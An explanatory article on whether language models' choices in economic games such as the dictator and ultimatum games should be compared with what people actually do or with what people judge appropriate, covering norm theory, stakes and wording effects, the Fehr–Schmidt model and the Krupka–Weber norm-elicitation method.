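# What people do or what people approve of: choosing the human benchmark for AI behaviour in economic games

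## Two kinds of norm, and why they can give opposite verdicts on a model

Economic games are short decision problems in which people divide or pool real money under fixed rules. Economists and psychologists have used them for decades to study fairness, selfishness and cooperation. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the models' choices with a human standard. A model's behavioural alignment is how closely its choices match that standard. The two obvious candidates for the standard are what people do in the game and what people think one should do.

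The dictator game, the simplest of the games, shows how much the two norms can differ. One player decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. Suppose a researcher gives a language model $10 to divide, asks a hundred times, and gets the same answer every time: $5 each. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), which reviews the experiments, reports that human dictators most often give either nothing or half. Compared with those choices, the model's answers look like a poor imitation, because many people give little or nothing and the model never does. But nearly everyone, if asked which division is the most appropriate, names the equal split, and by that standard the model performs perfectly and better than the human players.

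A second model could give each possible amount as often as people do. It would pass the first test and do badly on the second. So one paper can call the always-half model "unlike humans" and another can call it "fair", and both can be correct about the same hundred answers.

### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms from injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what people in a population actually do in a situation. An injunctive norm is what they jointly recognise that one should or should not do there. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), the usual reference, argues that the two influence people for different reasons. What everyone does is probably sensible, and copying it saves thought. What others approve of matters because they may reward or punish. The two norms are easy to confuse because people mostly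 do what they approve of.

What people do can differ from what they approve of. Hardly anyone approves of littering, for example, but it is common in some places. Cialdini and colleagues ran the first of five field experiments on littering in a hospital parking garage with no bins. They either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, and put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car. Among 139 returning drivers, 41% of those who found the garage littered dropped the handbill, compared with 11% of those who found it clean. Some of the drivers had just seen a confederate drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. The gap was much wider for them, at 54% against 6%, than for drivers who had only seen the confederate walk past, at 32% against 14%.

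The team got the idea of testing the injunctive norm by accident, on a windy day when litter blew into a neat line against a wall, as if somebody had swept it up, and almost nobody littered. They went back to the garage and tested this on 127 visitors, some of whom saw scattered litter while others saw it swept into three piles. The piles showed equally well that people litter there, but they also suggested that somebody disapproved. When the confederate dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered among the scattered rubbish and 18% near the piles. When the confederate only walked past, the piles made almost no difference (33% and 29%).

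The last experiment, in a library car park, varied the message on the handbill instead of the state of the ground. Of the people whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% littered, compared with 25% of those whose handbill suggested visiting the art museum. The rates for messages about recycling, switching off lights and voting fell in between, and were lower for norms that other people had judged to be closer to the one against littering.

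Cialdini and colleagues could not check what drivers in a garage were attending to, and they admit that some of their results have other explanations. One result has also failed to replicate. Residents of a university dormitory littered less when a single piece of watermelon rind lay on an otherwise clean floor (3.6%) than when the floor was spotless (10.7%), supposedly because the rind made them notice how clean the rest was. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*, tested this in three experiments with 1,798 participants and found that a single piece of litter led to as much littering as a fully littered place. The difference between clean and littered places did replicate. A follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, also supports the influence of injunctive norms, since reminding people of the norm against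 littering reduced littering in both clean and dirty places.

Dropping a handbill is a yes-or-no choice, but a dictator dividing $10 in whole dollars has eleven options, and both norms have to cover all of them. When choices cluster around two different amounts, no single amount describes what most people do, so the descriptive norm has to be the whole distribution: how many people give $0, how many give $1, and so on. The injunctive norm likewise has to include a rating of how appropriate it is to give each amount. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, illustrate this with the norm about giving up a bus seat to an elderly person. To know that norm, one needs to know both how much people approve of giving up the seat and how much they disapprove of keeping it, since the disapproval may be severe in one group and mild in another. Economists usually collect such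 ratings with the Krupka–Weber task, a survey in which they pay people for matching the most common answer.

### Personal norms, and beliefs about other people

A personal norm is what an individual thinks is right, whatever others think. The injunctive norm is often close to the average of everybody's personal norms, but the two can differ a great deal. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose work on norms many of the economists draw on, gives the example of women who wear a veil though they privately see no duty to. Each believes that the others expect it of her, assumes they wear theirs out of conviction, and keeps quiet about her own view. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey of personal norms there would show little support for the veil, even though every woman could correctly report that the community expects her to wear one.

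Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines social norms in terms of two kinds of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough people in one's group behave a certain way. Normative expectations are beliefs that enough people in the group think one ought to behave that way and may punish those who do not. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow only as long as they hold both expectations. Moral norms differ in this respect, since "everyone else did it" can excuse someone for not paying dues but not for murder.

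The two expectations correspond to the two norms, but they are beliefs and can be wrong. In the early 1970s, an interviewer asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said they would, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If their answers were honest, their empirical expectation was far from the descriptive norm. Somebody who wants to know what people do should therefore watch them rather than ask them to guess. The injunctive norm can't be observed in the same way. Görges and Nosenzo treat it as made of second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people find appropriate, so the only way to measure it is to ask.

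| What one wants to know | How to find out in a dictator game |
|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | Let people play for money and record what they give |
| Empirical expectation | "How much do you think other people give?" |
| Personal norm | "How much do you think one should give?" |
| Normative expectation | "How much do you think other people believe one should give?" |
| Injunctive norm | Ask a whole group about other people's views of each possible gift, and see where the answers agree |

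Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini and colleagues do. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, Bicchieri keeps the term for things like fashions, where people do something because others do it. Brushing one's teeth in the morning would not count, because people would brush regardless, and keeping the whole $10 probably would not count either. Comparisons between models and people usually use the wider sense, in which any pattern of actual behaviour is a descriptive norm, whatever its cause.

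Bicchieri predicts that people follow their normative expectations when these conflict with their personal beliefs. A separate question is what people do when the descriptive and injunctive norms conflict, and the answer affects which benchmark suits which use.

### The games, and what a selfish player would do in them

Economists have a third benchmark that is older than either norm, a player who cares only about their own money. Capraro and colleagues describe what such a player does in each standard game.

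In the dictator game, a selfish player keeps everything. The recipient cannot retaliate, so the player has no self-interested reason to give, which makes the game a fairly clean test of other motives for giving.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest positive amount the rules allow, which is $1 out of $10 if the players deal in whole dollars. Real responders often reject low offers, so a proposer who offers $5 may be fair or may just fear a refusal. Human proposers tend to offer more than they think the responder would accept, so fear of refusal cannot fully explain their offers. One would have to check whether the same is true of a language model. An equal offer in the ultimatum game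 is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than an equal gift in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

The public goods game has more players. Each of n people starts with the same endowment, e, and puts some part of it, c, into a common pool. Every player then receives a fixed fraction, α, of everything in the pool, so that a player ends up with

e − c + α × (the sum of all contributions).

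The fraction is larger than 1/n and smaller than 1, and these two limits create the dilemma. With four players, $10 each and α = 0.5, a dollar in the pool pays 50 cents to each player, $2 in all, so the group gains from every contribution. But the contributor gets back only 50 cents of that dollar, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four reason this way, each ends with $10 instead of the $20 they would have had by contributing everything. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with $25 and the others with $15 each.

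In all three games, many people depart from the selfish choice, but this does not imply that they are irrational. The selfish prediction assumes that people value only their own money. Capraro and colleagues fault that assumption, but do not dispute that people pursue what they value. For example, a dictator who dislikes unequal outcomes enough does best, by their own standards, to give half.

### Three meanings of "normative"

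The word "normative" is easy to misread because writers use it in at least three senses. The first is what a group approves of. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* uses this sense, treating normativity as a matter of shared norms that people represent, follow and enforce. In the second sense, common in economics and game theory, the normative choice is the one a rational player would make, which in practice often means the one that earns the most money. The third sense, used in philosophy, is what is ethically right, whether or not anybody approves of it.

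For a dictator with $10, the first sense points to giving $5 and the second, on the usual assumption, to giving nothing. The third depends on one's ethics, and perhaps on facts the game leaves out, such as whether the recipient is poor. Bicchieri draws a similar distinction between two kinds of "ought". One gives advice about reaching a goal, as when people ought to drive on the right, where that is the rule, because they may die otherwise. The other states an obligation, as when one ought to cut a cake into equal parts.

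The first and third senses are the easiest to confuse, because the things people approve of in laboratory games are mostly nice. Bicchieri's hardest example, honour killing, shows the difference. In some communities relatives and neighbours expect a man to kill a woman of his family who they believe has shamed it, and they despise him if he refuses. This is a fully functioning injunctive norm, and it is abhorrent. So a high score against an injunctive norm shows that a model does what some population approves of, but not whether that population is right. Cialdini and colleagues add to the confusion by at one point using "normative" for whatever is most often done, or approved, or both. It is clearer to use "injunctive" or "appropriate" for the first sense, "payoff-maximising" for the second, and "ethically right" for the third.

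### Base models and post-trained models

"Aligned" has a similar problem, which comes from how developers make language models. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Given a description of a dictator game, a base model produces a likely continuation of the text, which may or may not be a sensible move. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions carried out well and on feedback, in which people or other AI systems judge the model's answers and the training makes the better-rated kind more likely. The result is a post-trained model, the kind used in chatbots. Some papers call such a model "aligned" and the base model "unaligned", but these labels refer to the training each model has had. An "aligned" model's choices in a given game may still be far from what people do, or from what they approve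 of, and only a comparison with human data can show whether they are.

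## Measuring what people do

Economists have run the dictator game so often that a rough descriptive benchmark already exists. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred published experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The average is low largely because so many people gave nothing, and those who gave something gave about 44% on average.

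*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which the mean offer by proposers in the ultimatum game is slightly above 40% and the most common offer is half. Responders in industrial societies usually accept average offers but often reject offers below 20% (Henrich, 2000). The ultimatum game therefore needs two benchmarks, one for what proposers offer and one for how often responders reject each possible offer.

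These figures are good enough for a first look, but most verdicts on language models depend on smaller differences, so the choice of human experiment matters a great deal. The safest benchmark comes from giving people and the language model the same instructions, sum and options. The next best is to give the language model the original instructions from a published experiment. Pooled averages are the weakest choice, because they mix experiments that differ in ways that affect giving. In some dictator games, for instance, participants know from the start who decides. In others, everybody decides as a dictator, and a draw afterwards settles whose decisions count. People give different amounts in these two versions.

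### Wording and stakes

An experiment in villages in Northeast India shows how much a human benchmark can change. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested whether people still reject unfair offers when rejection is expensive. Earlier experiments had compared sums such as $10 and $100 and found little difference. One problem was that proposers rarely make very unfair offers, so responders had few to reject.

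The team dealt with this through the instructions. These explained that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. The sums ranged from 20 rupees, or less than two hours' local wages, to 20,000 rupees, or about 1,600 hours' wages. There were 916 participants, half of them proposers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, give the average offers:

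| Sum to divide (rupees) | Number of proposers | Mean offer | Mean offer in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 201 | 24.2% | about 5 |
| 200 | 124 | 17.4% | about 35 |
| 2,000 | 109 | 14.4% | about 290 |
| 20,000 | 24 | 12.1% | about 2,400 |

As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share but more money. Everyone read the same kind of instructions, so the wording can't explain the decline in share. The wording probably helps explain why offers were only 24% even at the smallest stake, far below the usual 40%, though the villagers also differ from the usual participants in other ways. Some villagers had earned an average of 493 rupees in an earlier task, which made no detectable difference to their offers.

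Responders became less likely to reject low offers as the stakes rose. The blog post *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports that they turned down only one of the 24 offers at the highest stake, but more than a quarter at the second-highest stake, which was worth about a month's income. However, 24 pairs is a small sample, and the fall in offers between the two highest stakes could easily be due to chance, unlike the fall between the 20-rupee and 200-rupee stakes.

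A language model that offered 40% in the ultimatum game would be close to the usual human average, but about twice as generous as the Indian proposers, whose overall mean offer was 19%. The comparison with the Indian proposers is fair only if the model has read the same text that nudged them towards low offers, so Polachek and colleagues gave ten language models nearly the original text.

Even identical words may affect a language model differently than a person, because developers have trained the model to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in one example that Polachek and colleagues print, it goes back and forth between what a human would offer and what the instructions seem to call for. A person might do the same, but a low offer from a language model could come from obedience rather than selfishness, and we can't tell which from the offer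 alone.

### Options and populations

In the dictator game, the dictator can usually give money but not take it. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some of nearly 200 dictators also take money from the other player. Far fewer of these dictators gave anything. But many dictators, with or without the option to take, did not make the most selfish choice available.

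This is hard to explain if people have a fixed taste for giving. Someone who prefers to give the recipient $2 should still prefer it when they could also take $5 but don't want to. One explanation is that the extra options change how people judge giving nothing, which is the meanest choice in the ordinary game but a fairly decent one when the dictator could have taken the other player's money. Krupka and Weber later tested this explanation by asking people how appropriate each choice was.

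The finding also complicates the use of pooled data. Engel coded whether each experiment had an option to take, and found no significant effect on giving. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found his results robust except for this one. In their analysis, the option to take reduced giving, as List had found.

Adding an option to take money makes dictators less generous, but presenting the whole decision as taking makes them more generous. In a "taking game", the money starts with the recipient, and the dictator decides how much of it to take. The possible outcomes can be the same as in the ordinary dictator game, with only the starting point changed. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments covering 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left the recipient with more in this version. Anyone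 who rewrites a dictator game for a language model, perhaps to make it sound less like a textbook exercise, could easily change the human benchmark without noticing.

Researchers must also choose which people to measure. Until about 2000, almost all the participants in such experiments were university students. Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran ultimatum, dictator and public goods games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. The mean ultimatum offer was just over a quarter of the sum in the least generous society and more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society as a whole behaved as selfish players would.

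Responders also differ between societies. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, well above the level at which rejections become common in industrial societies. A 30% offer from a language model would be slightly low by the standards of most laboratories, generous in some societies and likely to be rejected in others. "Humanlike" therefore has no definite meaning here unless the comparison population is specified.

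### Why the average is not enough

Even when the game and the population are right, matching the average proves little. A language model that gave $2.80 out of $10 every time would match Engel's average for dictators, and so would one that gave everything 28% of the time and nothing otherwise, but neither would be playing the way people do.

A model's average offer can look human because unusually high and unusually low offers cancel out. Araujo and Uhlig found this in one of the six language models they tested in the ultimatum game. Llama 3.3, the larger of two models from Meta, offered 44% on average across all conditions, which is about what people offer. But with $10 at stake, it offered roughly 90% when it played for itself against another AI, and roughly 20% when it advised a human on what to offer.

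So the comparison should use the whole distribution of human choices. Descriptive distance, the gap between that distribution and the language model's, would be large in all these cases. If a publication includes only averages, the most useful additional figures to look for are the shares of dictators who give nothing and who give half, since so many do one or the other.

A human distribution usually comes from many people who each decided once, while a language model's comes from one system that answered many times. The spread of the model's answers depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Raising the temperature may spread the answers out, but it won't necessarily reproduce the mix of selfish and generous players found among people.

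A person who gives half every time is ordinary, but a city full of such people would be remarkable. A language model therefore has to reproduce the whole distribution of human choices if it stands in for a population, as in a simulated survey, but not if it stands in for one player.

### The Fehr–Schmidt model

A full distribution is a lot of numbers, and it covers only one game. Economists often summarise behaviour instead with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It assumes that people like money and dislike inequality, and that they may mind being behind more or less than they mind being ahead. For two players, where x is one's own payoff and y is the other player's, one's satisfaction, or utility, is

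U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The weight α applies when a player is behind, and β applies when the player is ahead. If both are zero, the formula describes a selfish player.

Take a dictator who has a sum S and gives away g, which is no more than half. The dictator keeps S − g and is ahead by S − 2g, so that

U = (S − g) − β(S − 2g) = (1 − β)S + (2β − 1)g.

While the dictator is ahead, each dollar given changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. Losing the dollar subtracts 1, but the gap narrows by two dollars, because the dictator has one less and the recipient one more, and this adds 2β. Giving therefore raises utility only if β is greater than 0.5, in which case every dollar raises it until the two have equal amounts. Beyond that point the dictator falls behind, and each further dollar lowers the utility of anyone who doesn't enjoy being behind. So a dictator with β above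 0.5 gives exactly half, one with β below 0.5 gives nothing, and one with β at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between all gifts up to half.

With $10 and a β of 0.6, for example, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and an equal split is worth 5. With a β of 0.3, keeping everything is worth 7, and an equal split is still worth 5.

The weight on being behind, α, explains rejections. A responder who accepts a share s of the sum, where s is less than half, gets s and is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so it is worth zero. Accepting is better if s − α(1 − 2s) is positive, which requires s to be greater than α / (1 + 2α). A responder with an α of 1 therefore rejects anything below a third. If dislike of inequality was their only reason, the Kenyan farmers who turned down 30% must have had an α above 0.75.

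Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. More precise estimates count for more in their pooled figures, but the last two columns below are simple averages.

| Weight | Applies when one is | Pooled estimate | 95% interval | Average from strategic games | Average from individual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
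| α | behind | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| β | ahead | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

An α of 0.467 implies that a responder rejects offers below about 24%, which is close to what people do. The β of 0.331 appears to match behaviour poorly. Because it is below 0.5, it implies that a dictator gives nothing, whereas about 64% of real dictators give something.

The trouble arises partly because the pooled figure averages over different people. Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. The average is 0.315, almost the same as the pooled estimate, but in such a population 40% of dictators give half. Imitating people with this formula therefore requires the spread of β as well as its average.

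The formula would not fit even with the spread. It predicts too many equal splits for Fehr and Schmidt's population, since only about 17% of real dictators give half, and it can't explain why anybody would give 20% or 30%. Its straight-line form makes every dollar given, up to the equal split, equally worthwhile, so a dictator would give either nothing or half. Some economists add a term for the square of the gap, which makes large gaps disproportionately unpleasant and allows gifts in between.

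Estimates also depend on the method of measurement. Estimates of α are much higher when they come from strategic games, where the other player's actions also affect the outcome, than when one person chooses between divisions. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the view that α in strategic games also reflects reciprocity, the wish to punish somebody who has been unkind. Estimates of β, by contrast, are lower in strategic games. A language model's β estimated from dictator games should therefore be compared with human estimates from similar choices.

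It is uncertain whether people mind being behind more than being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed. After a correction for possible publication bias, the pooled α (aversion to being behind) falls to 0.340 and the pooled β (aversion to being ahead) rises to 0.400. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias, so it makes sense to use the uncorrected figures, but a comparison that depends on α being larger than β has weak support. Most of the studies also used college students, and participants in southern Europe minded being ahead more than those in northern Europe and the United States did.

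### Whether a chatbot could pass for a player

*A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of a chatbot with human players. Without using such formulas, the researchers had two versions of ChatGPT play a set of classic games and compared the chatbots' choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Alan Turing, whose test the title refers to, proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person. In this version of the test, the researchers drew one choice from the chatbot and one from a random person, then checked which was more common among people.

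The newer chatbot, based on GPT-4, was statistically indistinguishable from a random human on this test. But the chatbots' choices often differed from the average and the most common human choice, and those that differed tended to be more altruistic and cooperative.

These results are compatible because the test is easy to pass without playing as people do. A language model that always keeps everything in the dictator game would never lose a comparison, because giving nothing is the most common choice among people, yet it would resemble only 36% of dictators. One that always gives half would also do well. If half is the second most common gift, it would lose to the 36% of people who give nothing, tie with the 17% who give half and beat the other 47%. A language model that passes could therefore be one of the players, but a hundred copies of it might not behave like a hundred people.

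Later researchers applied a stricter test than whether a choice is plausible. They changed the situation and checked whether the language model's choices changed as people's do. Polachek and colleagues varied the stakes, and of the ten language models they tested, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced its offers as the sum grew, as the Indian proposers had. But its offers averaged about 2%, far lower than theirs. Araujo and Uhlig varied both the stakes and whether the other player was a human or an AI. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated the Fehr–Schmidt weights for language models, which can be compared with the human estimates.

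Language models have been trained on text about these experiments, which complicates all of this work. When Polachek and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for an offer, its response included the claims that people often reject less than 20% and that proposers tend to offer 30% to 40%. Cook and colleagues also found that language models drew on the economic literature in their written reasoning. Araujo and Uhlig, however, examined the reasons their language models gave and concluded that copying known results played little or no role.

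If a language model does recall the human results, a close match with them is weak evidence of how it would act in a situation nobody has written about. Researchers can use less familiar games or disguise the familiar ones. But people too may play a disguised game differently, so researchers have to collect new human data for it.

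## Measuring what people judge appropriate: the Krupka–Weber coordination game

To measure an injunctive norm, researchers have to ask people about it, but the answers have no consequences for the people giving them. Someone who would keep all $10 can still say that sharing is right, and someone with an unusual opinion may report it faithfully when the researcher wanted to know what the group thinks. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber proposed paying people to predict each other's answers. This has become the most widely used method for measuring norms in experimental economics, according to Charness, Dimant and colleagues in *Experimental methods* (2025).

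### How the task works

Raters read a description of a $10 dictator game but don't play it. For each of the eleven possible gifts, they say whether giving that amount would be very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate. They usually rate several situations. At the end, the experimenter draws one situation and one action at random, finds the most common rating of that action in the session, and pays a bonus to everyone who gave that rating.

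The bonus turns the survey into a coordination game, in which players earn money by choosing the same thing. If everyone else calls a $3 gift "somewhat inappropriate", it pays to say so too, and the same is true of any other rating. Since the payment rule favours none of the four ratings, raters need another clue about what the others will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out as the one others are likely to choose. Krupka and Weber assume that when the question is about social appropriateness, the rating that stands out is the one that fits the shared view.

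Suppose a rater privately thinks it is acceptable for a dictator to keep a windfall but expects most people to disapprove. To earn the bonus, this rater should answer "very socially inappropriate". A private opinion is useful only as a clue to what others think. If there is no shared view, the answers should scatter, which the researcher can see in the data.

The scale has no neutral option because the midpoint would be a focal point. Raters who only wanted to match could all have chosen it, whatever they thought of the action. Krupka and Weber used four ratings because fewer would have hidden differences between actions and more would have made matching too hard. Some later studies used six.

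Krupka and Weber score the four ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them over all raters. The average for an action a is N(a), and the averages for all the available actions make up the norm profile. The scores are evenly spaced for convenience. Nobody has shown that the step from "somewhat appropriate" to "very appropriate" is as large as the step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", and Charness and colleagues warn that some analyses depend on the steps being equal. Krupka and Weber's main results also hold with the median rating instead of the average.

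### The norm profile of the dictator game

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan for their first experiment. The standard dictator game was rated by 107 of them, and the other 92 rated a "bully" version, in which each player starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The two versions allow the same final divisions and differ only in what the dictator must do to reach them.

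| Recipient ends up with | Standard game | N(a) | Bully game | N(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take nothing | 0.93 |
| $6 | Give $6 | 0.57 | Give $1 | 0.48 |
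| $7 | Give $7 | 0.42 | Give $2 | 0.31 |
| $8 | Give $8 | 0.32 | Give $3 | 0.20 |
| $9 | Give $9 | 0.22 | Give $4 | 0.10 |
| $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

Each entry is easy to check against the raters' answers. For the equal split in the standard game, 83% chose "very appropriate", 14% "somewhat appropriate", 3% "somewhat inappropriate" and nobody "very inappropriate". The score is therefore

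0.83 × 1 + 0.14 × 1/3 + 0.03 × (−1/3) + 0 × (−1) = 0.87.

Giving more than half gets a lower rating than giving half, and the rating keeps falling as the gift grows. A language model that always gave away all $10 would score 0.18, compared with 0.87 for one that always gave $5. Krupka and Weber suggest that people may see such gifts as "too generous", like an overly expensive present.

The averages also don't show how much raters agree. Giving $4 and giving all $10 have almost the same score, but 61% of raters called the $4 gift "somewhat appropriate", while ratings of the $10 gift were split, with 43% calling it "very appropriate" and 26% "very inappropriate". Anyone using the profile as a benchmark should therefore also look at the distribution of ratings, especially for gifts above half.

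People rate every division that leaves the dictator ahead as less appropriate in the bully game than in the standard game. When the recipient ends up with $2, the most common rating is "somewhat inappropriate" if the dictator gave the $2, but "very inappropriate" if the dictator took $3. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't represent this difference, because it depends only on what each player ends up with.

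The raters also judged several games from earlier experiments, including List's, with and without the option to take money. Keeping the whole $5 scored −0.75 in List's ordinary game, but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken a further $1 from the other player. This supports the idea that an option to take makes giving nothing seem more appropriate. In another experiment, dictators could leave with $10 before the game began without the recipient ever learning about it, and many did. The raters scored leaving at −0.07, far better than playing and keeping everything, although the dictator gets the same amount either way.

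### Trading money against appropriateness

Krupka and Weber combine the norm profile with money in a formula for how much a person values an action:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a).

Here π(a) is the money the person ends up with, V is the value they place on it, and γ is their norm weight. Somebody with a norm weight of zero always takes the most money.

Suppose that each dollar is worth exactly 1, so that V(π) = π. In the standard game, keeping everything is then worth 10 − 0.80γ, and an equal split is worth 5 + 0.87γ. The equal split is better when

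5 + 0.87γ > 10 − 0.80γ,

that is, when 1.67γ > 5, or γ > 2.99. In the bully game the two ratings are further apart, at 0.93 and −0.90, so the equal split is better as soon as γ exceeds 5/1.83, or 2.73.

This explains how people's behaviour can differ from their judgements of what is appropriate. Two dictators in the standard game could make the same judgements, and so give identical answers in the survey, but one could have a γ of 2 and the other a γ of 4. The first values keeping everything at 8.40 and splitting equally at 6.74, so this dictator keeps the $10. The second values the same choices at 6.80 and 8.48, so this dictator gives half. In a population of such people, the injunctive norm is to give half, however many of them keep everything. That number depends on how much they care about the norm compared with money.

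The formula also yields two predictions about the bully game. More people should split the money equally, because every more profitable choice has become less appropriate. Among those who still leave the recipient with less than half, a larger share should take everything. Taking everything was already so inappropriate that its rating hardly fell, while the ratings for leaving the recipient some money, but less than half, fell considerably.

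With money valued this simply, however, nobody should give $1 to $4. Giving $4, for example, beats keeping everything only when γ is above 4.26, and at that point giving $5 is even better. The Fehr–Schmidt formula has the same problem with small gifts. Krupka and Weber therefore treat choices as partly random when they fit their formula to real data. Each action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power u(a), so people choose actions with higher utility more often, but not always.

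### What dictators actually did

The second experiment tested the predictions on 106 dictators. They had stayed behind after lectures at Carnegie Mellon University and knew nothing about the ratings. Each dictator privately moved dollar bills between two envelopes and dropped the recipient's envelope into a box, so that nobody could tell who had given what. The recipient ended up with $2.46 on average in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game.

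The table compares their choices with the probabilities that follow from the formula and the weights that Krupka and Weber estimated.

| Recipient ends up with | Standard, actual | Standard, formula | Bully, actual | Bully, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Both predictions were correct. Equal splits were about twice as common in the bully game, and among dictators who left the recipient with less than $5, the share who left nothing rose from 40% to 52%. The formula predicts the direction of these changes correctly but understates their size. Krupka and Weber also estimated the weights from these same choices, so the fit is less impressive than it may look. In a harder test, they used the weights to predict choices in List's experiment and in the one where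 dictators could leave the game, and again got the main changes roughly right.

The estimated weights are 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for each point of appropriateness, so one point is worth 1.858/0.656, or $2.83. Across the two-point scale from −1 to 1, people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, though no available choice is that extreme. In the standard game, the equal split is 1.67 points more appropriate than keeping everything, a difference worth $4.73, slightly less than the $5 it costs. In the bully game, the difference is worth $5.18, slightly more than the cost. A dictator with these weights would be close to indifferent in both games, which may be why a small change in the description had such a large effect.

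Krupka and Weber found almost the same willingness to pay, $5.68, in the experiment where dictators could leave. In List's experiment it was only $2.67. Pooling all three gives $4.95, which is why the usual summary is that people give up about $5 to act appropriately. But List's dictators divided $5 instead of $10, so $5.66 and $2.67 are each a little over half of the sum at stake. People may give up a certain share of the money rather than a fixed number of dollars. Krupka and Weber note that weights from the $10 games predict too much fairness in the $5 game, and they expect much larger stakes to need different weights. A norm weight estimated from a $10 game is therefore a poor guide to what somebody would do with $1,000.

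### Whether payment and wording matter

The original instructions are somewhat contradictory, since raters must say what they believe is appropriate but earn a bonus for matching everyone else. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether this matters by giving six versions of the task to 1,228 people on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In three versions, raters saw a reminder of the bonus once, with every question or never. In a fourth, they guessed how most people would rate each gift, which removed the contradiction. The last two versions paid no bonus. Raters gave their own ratings in one and guessed most people's ratings in the other.

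The ratings were nearly the same in all six versions. The one exception was the fourth, which produced different ratings for gifts of $0 to $3 in the first of two experiments. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, or among people who had understood how they would be paid. Many had not understood, and in the first experiment only 52% could say afterwards whether they were supposed to give their own view or other people's. A compulsory comprehension test raised this to 69% in the second experiment, again with little effect on the ratings.

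It still matters whether raters understand the question. König-Kersting points out that in the dictator game, people's own views are close to what they believe others think, so a rater who answers the wrong question still gives about the right answer. On topics where the two differ, the same confusion could distort the result.

A change in layout may have mattered more than the wording. König-Kersting showed the eleven gifts one at a time in random order instead of in a sorted list, and the average ratings ranged only from −0.10 to 0.56, compared with −0.80 to 0.87 in Krupka and Weber's experiment. König-Kersting suspects that the random order narrowed the range, but the experiment did not test this. When ratings vary less across gifts, the same choices imply a larger norm weight, so a benchmark from one layout may not suit a comparison that uses another.

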